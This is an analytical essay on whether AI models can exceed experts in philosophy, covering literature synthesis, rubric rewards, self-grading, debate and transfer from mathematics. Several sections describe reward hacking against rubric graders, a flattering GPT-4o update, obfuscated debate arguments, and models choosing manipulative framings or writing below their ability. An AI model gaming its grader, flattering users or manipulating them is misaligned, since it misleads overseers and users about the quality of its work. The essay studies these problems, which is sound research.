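Averaging works only when many people have addressed the same question, but a model can also connect findings from people who have never read one another's work. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less likely to clump. Others reported thick blood and clumping platelets in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

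In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed symptoms in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another illness. Swanson had found a good hypothesis by reading, but it took a trial to show which patients it was true for.

A model has an advantage in finding links between articles. A scholar who read ten articles a week for forty years would finish about 20,000, and training data can include many times that number. But a million articles form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of those pairs would yield nothing useful. A model that could suggest a link between any two articles would still need a way to tell which links were worth testing.

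Errors also accumulate along the chain. In SCORE, a large replication programme, about half of the tested claims from social-science papers replicated. If two such claims are independent, both hold in only about a quarter of cases. Even two true findings may not connect. A training course might raise confidence in some students, while confidence might improve grades only in others.

Synthesis has also worked in the humanities. In the 1920s the classicist Milman Parry argued that Homer's stock phrases came from a long poetic tradition. Around the time of his doctoral defence, he learned of Matija Murko's research on singers in Yugoslavia who performed long epics without a written text. This helped him conclude that the Homeric poems had grown out of oral performance, and in the 1930s he recorded hundreds of songs in Yugoslavia to test the comparison. A model trained on both literatures might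 have suggested the link earlier, but it could not have supplied the recordings Parry used to test it.

I think connecting separate literatures is the most promising route that needs no new feedback, because academic specialisation keeps producing groups of researchers who don't read each other's work. It is less promising for the central questions of philosophy. Specialists on free will, for example, already know one another's main arguments, so the connections still to be made are more likely to be with neighbouring fields.

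### More effort per question

A model can also spend far more effort on one question than any scholar would. A referee rarely checks all 2,000 footnotes in a history book against their sources, but a model with access to the sources could. It could also compare every surviving copy of a medieval text, or look for the same coding error in thousands of data sets. These tasks require little originality, and scholars leave them undone mainly because they take too long.

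For harder questions, much depends on whether somebody can recognise a good answer. If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a sound new argument, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, three hundred attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can then pick out the correct proof, but a philosopher would have to find about three good arguments among 297 bad ones, many of which might look just as persuasive. If training has left the model unable to produce the right idea at all, more attempts won't help.

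Attempts by the same model are not independent either. They use the same parameters, so if one attempt misses an assumption, the others may well miss it too. A vote among a thousand copies would then resemble the case in the last row of the table above. Varying the instructions or using models from several companies should help, but those companies train their models on much of the same writing.

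Some evidence also suggests that longer reasoning stops improving accuracy beyond a certain point. In tests of six models from 2025, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* found that accuracy rose with the length of the response up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Models may write most on the questions they can't answer, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused mistakes. The limit may be much higher for newer models.

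### Which expert errors a model can remove

Scattered errors include calculation mistakes, misremembered sources and gaps in what one person has read. They also account for much of the random variation in individual forecasts and some of the disagreement among the research teams that got different answers from the same immigration or trading data. A model could remove many of these errors without being told the right answers. That would probably make it more accurate than the typical social scientist, and on some questions more accurate than the best one.

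Averaging many writers' work does not remove the errors they share. Journals prefer striking results, so published effects are too large on average, as the SCORE replications suggest. A model that averaged more and more of these articles would become more confident in the inflated figures. Averaging also wouldn't help if economists all lacked the same data, or if historians all relied on one chronicler whose rivals' accounts had been lost. Philosophers in the same camp often share errors, so a majority vote would mostly measure the size of each camp.

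A model could still correct some shared errors, because the evidence against them already exists in writing. The Genovese court records, for example, were available long before 2007. But pretraining doesn't particularly teach a model to give one court record more weight than a hundred textbooks, and sampling at a low temperature makes the model more likely to repeat the textbooks' account.

The room for a model to surpass experts by learning from human writing therefore lies mostly between the expert ceiling and the data ceiling. It is largest where experts have made different mistakes or have not had time to read and compare the existing work. This is true of a good deal of history and empirical social science, but much less so of the dispute over free will, where the arguments are well known and any mistake is probably shared by thousands of philosophers.

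## Training a model when there is no answer key

Pretraining can remove errors that differ from one expert to the next, but it leaves most of the errors experts share. To correct those, a model needs feedback that goes beyond what people have already written. A proof checker can provide it in mathematics, but a person or another model has to score an essay on free will, and training raises that score whether or not the essays improve.

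### Human preference ratings

One substitute for an answer key is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Nobody can rate every answer in a training run, so the developer collects many comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a number *r*, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

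An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons between them. The language model then trains on these scores.

Reward models can learn to predict readers' taste in stories from examples of which stories readers preferred. On LitBench, a 2025 collection of story comparisons from Reddit, reward models trained on about 44,000 comparisons agreed with readers on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general model without that training.

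*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) notes that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. People's ratings can also favour flattery. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model far too agreeable, and later said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hiring philosophers as raters would help with flattery but not with disagreement, since a Kantian and a utilitarian may prefer different essays, each for what they consider excellent reasons.

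### Rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues replaced the single preference with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They used about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number in science. For each one, a strong model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, such as facts a good answer should mention. A small model then wrote sixteen answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. If criterion *j* has weight *wⱼ*, and *cⱼ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

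*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*.

In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, this training produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings given without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, so some of the improvement was in accuracy.

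But the strong model had used a reference answer to write the criteria. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, rubrics of this kind led to a score of 35.9%, against 32.0% for rubrics written without a reference answer and 23.9% for plain ratings. Rubrics can therefore help even without a reference answer, though less. In philosophy, the reference answer would be some philosopher's, and the rubric would probably reflect that philosopher's view of which points matter.

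### A worked example

Suppose the task is to defend compatibilism, which holds that determinism leaves room for free will. A good defence has to deal with the consequence argument. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth. Neither of those is up to us, so our actions aren't up to us either. A rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
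|---|---|
| 1. States a clear thesis | 1 |
| 2. Sets out the consequence argument correctly | 3 |
| 3. Gives a reason to reject one of its premises or steps | 3 |
| 4. Answers an objection to the essay's own position | 2 |
| 5. Attributes no view to a philosopher who did not hold it | 1 |

The model writes four answers. Answer A meets every criterion except the fourth, so its reward is (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.8. Answer B meets criteria 2 and 3 (0.6), C meets 1 and 2 (0.4), and D meets 1 and 5 (0.2).

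A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the formula for the group-relative advantage as

*Âᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − μ) / σ,

where *Rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here μ = 0.5 and σ = √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so A's advantage is 0.3/0.224 ≈ 1.34. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

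D might have included two more sentences: "Some appeal to the consequence argument. Critics may object that determinism makes us puppets, but puppets lack free will and we do not." The first names the argument without explaining it, and the second assumes what the essay is supposed to show. A careless grader might still credit criteria 2 and 4, which would raise D's reward to 0.7. The group's mean would then be 0.625 and its standard deviation about 0.148.

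| Answer | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +1.18 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.52 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.7 | +0.51 |

Training now makes D more probable and B less probable, although B contains a real reason to reject the consequence argument and D does not. If "Critics may object" earns credit on hundreds of other questions too, the model will use the phrase habitually.

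### Reward exploitation

Researchers call it reward exploitation, or reward hacking, when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The grader may misapply the rubric, as with answer D, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To study the first, they trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read into an answer something it had not stated, or accepted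 a point that was merely on the same topic.

The second problem remained even with a better grader. When the three strong models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they chose the trained model's answer over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they chose the original's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

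Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. This would also be true of philosophy essays, where a model could get credit for raising every standard objection without making a good argument. However, these comparisons relied on models throughout, and Mahmoud and colleagues can't rule out that the judges shared blind spots.

Yang and colleagues tracked when the damage begins. On medical questions, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger grader's score for the same answers peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then fell. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. For their largest model, this raised the stronger grader's average score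 late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science, so the method mostly slows the decline.

### Models that grade themselves

A model can grade its own answers if it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short stories with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The small model wrote several stories and chose the best one, and a stronger model usually preferred that story to one from a single attempt.

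They then used a frozen copy of the model as the grader. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories, and the copy compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every hundred steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half of the total weight. Changing the criteria kept the model improving for more than a thousand steps, while training with a fixed rubric levelled off after a few hundred. When they used only one criterion, overall quality peaked around step 100 and then fell, even though the stories kept getting better on that criterion.

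Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and overall they preferred the trained model's story in 70.5% of comparisons. The grader during training was the original model, so this is good evidence that a model can learn to write better than its grader. The model started from a low level, though. When a strong model compared its stories with those of an untrained model twice its size, it lost 88% of comparisons before training and still lost 60% afterward.

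Self-grading can also improve accuracy. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model that received rewards only for meeting its own criteria for good reasoning became better at competition mathematics, while one that received random rewards did not. The researchers could measure this because the problems had known answers, which the training did not use.

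### How well models judge philosophical arguments

Self-grading in philosophy depends on whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of conceptual arguments partly to measure this. It contains 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics, with 1,458 ratings from six people. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on these criteria:

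- centrality: how important the point it attacks is to the position;
- strength: how successfully it attacks that point;
- correctness: how far its claims are true;
- clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading;
- dead weight: how much of it has nothing to do with the criticism;
- single issue: how far it keeps to one problem;
- overall quality.

The raters agreed more closely with one another than with the best model. On the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the criteria, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

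Models were also ranked on whether they put critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did, with larger penalties for errors where Cooper saw a larger difference. GPT-5 came first with an error of 0.080, followed by o3-pro (0.083) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090). Random scoring gave an error of 0.173. The differences among the leaders were not statistically significant, but newer and larger models generally did better.

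Letting a model reason at length before scoring usually didn't help. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Cooper and colleagues thought the best ones were getting close to expert performance, so current frontier models may well have reached it on this dataset.

A model could score well as a grader without following the arguments, just by recognising the style of the critiques. The long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong, and those by models are disproportionately weak.

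One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes shows what a grader can miss. In the position text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and whatever she believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique between 0.00 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which could be false. The second premise introduces the moral content by implying that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. A critique that made this point received between 0.95 and 1.00.

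Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. According to the critique, the first premise was grammatically a description but still contained a hidden moral claim. This is a familiar and often correct complaint about arguments of this kind. A model trained on such scores would learn to make the complaint whenever "ought" appeared.

### A tournament of moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments improves its moral judgement. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. They then used Google's small Gemma-4 4B to generate arguments about each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

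For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and compared all 28 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. If the two orders produced different winners, the pair counted as a tie. The results were used as the reward, with a penalty for answers longer than the others in the group.

The model judged human-written arguments reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs with human quality scores, it gave a consistent verdict in about two-thirds of cases, and 78.5% of those verdicts matched the human preference. The match rate was 93% where people's preference was strongest.

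| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and halved its order effects, a weakness that philosophers also show in trolley cases. It did not make the model's judgements on the fables more accurate, and it made the model slightly more willing to accept a user's premises. The trained model used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Among the stylistic features that changed consistently, the reward favoured words of necessity most strongly.

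The team used one small model and trained each version only once. No person rated the model's arguments, so they may have improved by human standards. But the judge's ratings of argument quality matched people's fairly well, and training against that judge did not improve moral judgement on these tests. Choosing the moral of a fable is also quite different from weighing two duties, so a different test might have shown a benefit.

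### Debate before a judge

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, a judge picks a winner, and the winner receives the reward. The method is meant to let a judge tell who is right even on a question the judge couldn't answer alone. It assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could quote passages that a program checked against the story, and philosophers arguing about free will have no such text to quote.

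A dishonest debater can also argue for a false conclusion in a hundred plausible steps. The opponent may know that one step is wrong without being able to find it, which leaves the judge no reason to side with either debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Cooper and colleagues consider it at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without needing far more computation than the opponent. Their proof requires that small errors in the judge's estimates don't change the result much. That is hard to guarantee for a philosophical argument whose conclusion depends on the meaning of "could have done otherwise".

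### Outcomes that arrive later

Some questions have no answer key today but will have one next year. A developer can take questions that have already resolved, hide everything published after each one was asked, and reward the model for its probability *p*. A common penalty is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

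*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The expected penalty is lowest when *p* = *q*, so in the long run the model does best by giving the true probability. The score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used outcomes from a prediction market to train a model with only 14 billion parameters. It matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, and its probabilities were closer to how often events occurred.

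A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, however. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% will score better than the correct forecast 60% of the time. Detecting the overconfidence takes many independent outcomes, and a hundred questions about the same election provide fewer than a hundred. Some outcomes also come too late to be useful for training. A model can practise on last year's elections, but not on the effects a school reform will have in thirty years. Estimates of how a minimum-wage rise affected jobs can never be checked against an outcome.

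Philosophy has few outcomes that a model could be trained to predict. A developer could reward a model for predicting which papers philosophers will cite in ten years, but that would teach it what philosophers find interesting, not whether the papers are right.

### Whether a model can pass its grader

A simple calculation shows how a model could become better than its grader. Suppose a share *p* of its answers are good, and the grader picks the good answer from a mixed pair with probability *a*. If we draw two answers and keep the one the grader prefers, the share of good answers among those we keep is

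*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1).

With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.7, the share rises from 20% to 26.4%. If the model learns to match the answers we keep and we repeat the process, the share approaches 100%, even though the grader still misjudges 30% of mixed pairs. So a fallible grader is enough, as long as its mistakes are scattered.

But more training makes the model worse if some bad answers reliably fool the grader. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are impressive but wrong, and the grader prefers them to any other answer 90% of the time. Replacing *a* with 0.9 in the same formula gives them a share of about 10% after four rounds and 65% after eight.

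The experiments include cases that resemble both patterns. The story-writing models came to write better than their grader, and the mathematics model became more accurate by its own criteria. The medical models improved at first and then exploited their grader, while the moral-argument model mostly shifted towards what its judge preferred. Graded training can apparently make a model produce better work than its grader can, but only in ways the grader can recognise, and only until the model learns to exploit what the grader misses.

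In medicine, a developer can check facts or ask a stronger grader to find out when a model has started exploiting its grader's blind spots, and then stop the training. In philosophy, the most worrying blind spots are those the grader picked up from philosophers' own writing, because expert readers might approve of the same bad arguments. A newer model could be a better grader, but only if something other than the old grader's approval had improved its judgement.

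## Whether skill in checkable fields carries over to philosophy

Training on mathematics and programming can improve a model's reasoning without relying on anybody's approval. If that improvement carried over to philosophy, models could get better at questions such as free will without an answer key. There are several arguments that it will carry over, and researchers have looked for this effect in a few experiments.

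### The argument from evolution

Bentham’s Bulldog argues from an analogy with human beings, which has roughly four steps:

1. People know some things they can't check, including some philosophical truths.
2. Evolution never selected for philosophical accuracy. Nobody had more children because they were right about Newcomb's problem.
3. People's philosophical knowledge is therefore a by-product of a general ability to reason.
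4. Training gives models a general ability to reason, so they should acquire philosophical knowledge too.

Step 1 is plausible for some questions. No observation can rule out that the universe began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, but we seem to know that it didn't. Most philosophers also reject logical positivism, which holds that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. However, a better expert would be most useful on questions such as free will, where it is much less clear that anyone knows the answer.

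Step 3 is more doubtful in ethics. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped our moral attitudes without regard to any independent moral truth. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they had a duty to care for them. If moral truth is independent of our attitudes, attitudes formed this way would be mostly right only by a remarkable coincidence. A model that learned its moral intuitions from human writing would have the same problem.

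Better reasoning might not solve it, because reasoning may only make beliefs coherent. Take three claims about an imagined hospital:

- An act is right whenever it produces the most welfare.
- Killing one healthy patient for organs that will save five others would produce the most welfare.
- Killing that patient would be wrong.

These claims can't all be true. A utilitarian can become consistent by dropping the third, and a Kantian by dropping the first. A model trained on proofs would detect the conflict at once, but that training gives it no reason to drop one claim rather than the other. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a thinker with the wrong starting points might remain wrong, and considers it an open question whether general superintelligence would include philosophical ability.

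Models may also lack experiences that people rely on. For example, a system that can't feel pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models pick up human intuitions from their training data, and that current ones already agree that pointless agony is bad. Picking up these intuitions would help a model match human judgement on pain, but not improve on it.

### Generations of graders

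The same essay proposes training models in stages. Philosophers grade a model and train it until it is somewhat better than they are. That model then grades its successor, and so on. At each stage, the grader judges the quality of the reasoning, not whether the conclusion seems right.

This depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. It is certainly easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent than to write like him. When Motwani and colleagues had models choose the best of their own stories, an 8-billion-parameter model gained more from choosing than a 4-billion-parameter one, and both gained more when they had more stories to choose from. If this advantage keeps growing with model size, models could improve over many rounds, but the evidence comes from only two small models.

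Mistakes could also build up along the way. Suppose each generation passes on 90% of what its grader knew about good philosophy, and nobody restores the rest. The share of the original standard that survives *n* generations is 0.9ⁿ, so after five it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

After ten generations it is about 35%. To keep 90% after five generations, each one would have to pass on about 98%.

The result changes if something outside the chain can repair the losses. Let *fₙ* be the share that survives after *n* generations, and suppose that an outside check restores half of whatever is missing each time:

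*fₙ₊₁* = 0.9*fₙ* + ½(1 − 0.9*fₙ*).

The share then settles at about 91%. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this job for any number of generations. In philosophy, human experts could do it for the early generations, but the ladder is meant to reach work they can no longer assess.

A later model that departs from the original standard might have dropped one of the philosophers' own mistakes, but it is hard to tell such an improvement from a new error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different models and trusting them where they agree. That would expose errors that arose by chance in one model, but not errors that all of them had learned from the same philosophers.

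### Choosing methods by their record

Bentham's Bulldog finds another plan more promising and credits it to Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent models to follow different rules of reasoning. The models might differ in how they weigh intuitions about particular cases against general principles, or simplicity against a close fit to the data. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate models philosophical questions.

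The plan would probably eliminate some bad methods. A model that accepts fallacies or ignores evidence against its first guess will do badly in forecasting, and those habits are no better in ethics. The harder problem is choosing between methods that do equally well on the tests. Consider two:

- Method A prefers simpler theories in every field.
- Method B prefers simpler theories in science, but in ethics it trusts firm intuitions about cases.

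Two methods, A and B, could give the same answers to every checkable question, and so get the same score, but still disagree about ethics. A might favour utilitarianism because it has a single principle, while B might reject it because of the hospital case. Asking more questions about physics or elections would not show which method to trust.

Scientists have a reason to value simplicity that ethicists lack, since simple theories in science have often predicted new observations. This weakens the argument that A is the more natural choice because it doesn't treat ethics as an exception. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best methods may differ between checkable and uncheckable fields, and that getting morality right might require starting with the right intuitions, but replies that superintelligent models would probably be free of some human biases, such as our failure to grasp the difference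 between a thousand deaths and a million. This is a good reason to expect fewer errors of that kind, but it doesn't show whether the intuition about the hospital is also a bias.

### Whether moral truths support one another

Skill in checkable fields would carry over to philosophy more easily if models could use the truths they can check to work out those they can't. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that true statements form a "relatively simple web" into which falsehoods don't fit. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) argues that this idea probably fails for ethics and politics.

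He illustrates the web with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single X. Suppose we know that the X is not in the top or bottom row, or in the right-hand square of the middle row. We can then infer that it is not in the right-hand column. Where truths are linked like this, a model could in principle fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes, much as a detective catches a lying witness whose story conflicts with the other facts.

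Queloz, drawing on value pluralism, doubts that truths about value are linked in this way. Pluralists hold that there are several basic values, that these often conflict, and that no common unit or general rule settles how to weigh one against another. For example, honesty may count against a lie that would spare a friend's feelings, while kindness counts in favour of it. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but on the pluralist view both beliefs about the lie can be right, and someone who decides to lie may reasonably still regret the dishonesty. On this view, a model that removed such conflicts to make its beliefs consistent would make them less accurate.

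Honesty can count against a lie while kindness counts in favour of it, and there is no contradiction unless the lie is both right and wrong overall. The more serious problem for a model is that the correct weight for each consideration may not follow from anything else it knows. It could learn how people balance honesty and kindness in ten thousand cases and still be unable to infer the correct balance in a new one.

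*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that the models are at fault, because current designs can reproduce and interpolate but struggle in any field to systematically recombine what they have learned. The new proofs of 2026 make that hard to accept as a general claim. Even if it is right, a better design could not infer a moral truth from other truths that don't imply it.

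Strohmaier thinks the links between questions make philosophy promising for AI. A question in metaphysics may depend on the meaning of a word, on what we can know, or on physics. A model can search all these areas for relevant claims, formalize published theories and look for counterexamples, on a scale no philosopher could match.

The two views are largely compatible, because Strohmaier discusses philosophy as a whole and Queloz mainly discusses questions of value. Whether determinism is compatible with free will, for example, depends partly on what "could have done otherwise" means, and a model might make progress by working out what follows from each definition. Even in ethics, many claims are logically connected, and Arrhenius used such connections to show that five conditions on populations conflict.

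But links of this kind don't show which claims to start from, because philosophers who dislike a conclusion can reject a premise instead. Links can also spread mistakes, since one false premise can lead to many other false beliefs. Dense connections should help a model most where it can hold some of the connected claims fixed, for example because physics or logic supports them, and least where every claim in the group is in dispute, as in much of ethics.

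Queloz also argues that some decisions belong to the person who has to make them. Nobody else can decide which considerations matter most to someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting. This limits models and professional ethicists alike, so it is not a reason to think that models can't surpass ethicists.

### Why philosophy may lag, except for proofs

Even if some skill carries over, models' ability in philosophy could fall further behind their ability in mathematics. Developers improve what they can measure, and they have no reliable measure of progress on questions such as free will. Pretraining may widen the gap, because the internet contains far more bad philosophical argument than bad published mathematics. Models might then improve at philosophy each year and still be much worse at it than at almost everything else.

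Formal proofs are the main exception. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that utilitarians often cite. It assumes that each person's preferences about risky options obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. With some technical conditions, society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

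*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ*,

where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and *aᵢ* is that person's weight. A computer can check the proof but not the axioms. In 1967 Peter Diamond, another economist, objected that if only one of two equally deserving people can receive a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. The axioms rule out that preference if the two outcomes are equally good.

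The mathematics in such results is often fairly simple by a mathematician's standards. It is harder to find axioms that people care about and a conclusion that surprises them. A model could derive thousands of theorems from different sets of axioms, but most would be trivial or already known. According to Strohmaier, sceptics about AI in philosophy complain that models dwell on minor technical points and rarely produce a new insight. He thinks the modest inventiveness models have already shown in mathematics is enough for trying out many formalisations. His view seems right for finding a counterexample to an existing theory, but less so for deciding which theory is worth formalising.

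### Ability and disposition

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability, meaning being good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, from its disposition to actually do that kind of philosophy. A good AI philosopher would need both. He expects sufficiently advanced models to have the capability by default and considers disposition the larger problem. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

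He expects this capability because a model better than humans at everything would also be better at human-like philosophy. That is true by definition, so it doesn't show that training on proofs and programs would produce such a model. He also lists skills that philosophy shares with other fields, including logic, legal analysis, well-calibrated forecasting and sensitivity to language. Developers can train models in some of these skills using reliable scores. A model with all of them might analyse arguments very well but still have no feedback on whether its moral premises were acceptable.

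Carlsmith thinks ethics is harder in this respect than forecasting and other fields that are difficult to test, because it never produces outcomes a developer could use to grade a model. If philosophers later came to agree, a developer could see how their opinions had changed but not whether they had improved.

Manipulation is his main example of why disposition matters. Suppose a model has to determine whether a certain way of persuading people is acceptable. It may be able to predict that people will approve of the method under one description and object under another. Asking people isn't enough to settle the question, because the description the model chooses influences their answer. A model might be able to identify the description people would consider fair on reflection and still use the one that wins approval.

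If training has rewarded agreeable answers, a model's essays on tests of philosophical skill may also be weaker than the best it could write, so a poor essay is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the ability. Even a model that has shown the ability by writing a good essay may not use it when a user would prefer a different conclusion.

### Experiments on carry-over

Researchers have tested whether skill carries over by training a model in one field and measuring it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than twenty publicly available models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct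 final answers, and the other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

| Average score on four tests | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false claims | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation lowered its scores in the third group. Reinforcement raised scores in all three groups. Most of the gain in the second group came from planning, which rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and most of the gain in the third came from questions about a conversation, which rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Scores as low as 10 may mean that the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning.

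Other results are less encouraging. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on knowledge-intensive subjects. Training on knowledge-intensive subjects did help with mathematics and code. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found, like Huan and colleagues, that reinforcement learning preserves a model's other skills better than imitation does, but reported only limited gains outside mathematics.

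Skill may carry over because training draws out knowledge a model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science all benefited from training in other fields, and suggested that this was because they are so common in pretraining data. Tasks in logic, simulation and reading tables improved little unless models were trained on them directly. Philosophy is well represented in books and on the internet, so it might benefit too. But if carry-over mostly makes existing knowledge easier to use, it would help a model match philosophers more than surpass them.

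The largest gains on open-ended tasks come from a more recent experiment. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, rewarding some for correct answers and others according to a reward model's scores. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests of open-ended conversation in which another language model compares each answer with a standard one.

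| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner: many fields, checked answers | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked mathematics answers made the model far better at conversation, which is clear evidence of carry-over. But General-Reasoner did hardly any better with 46 times as many prompts, so adding more checkable questions may not help much more. Training on conversation raised the open-ended scores much more, and improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

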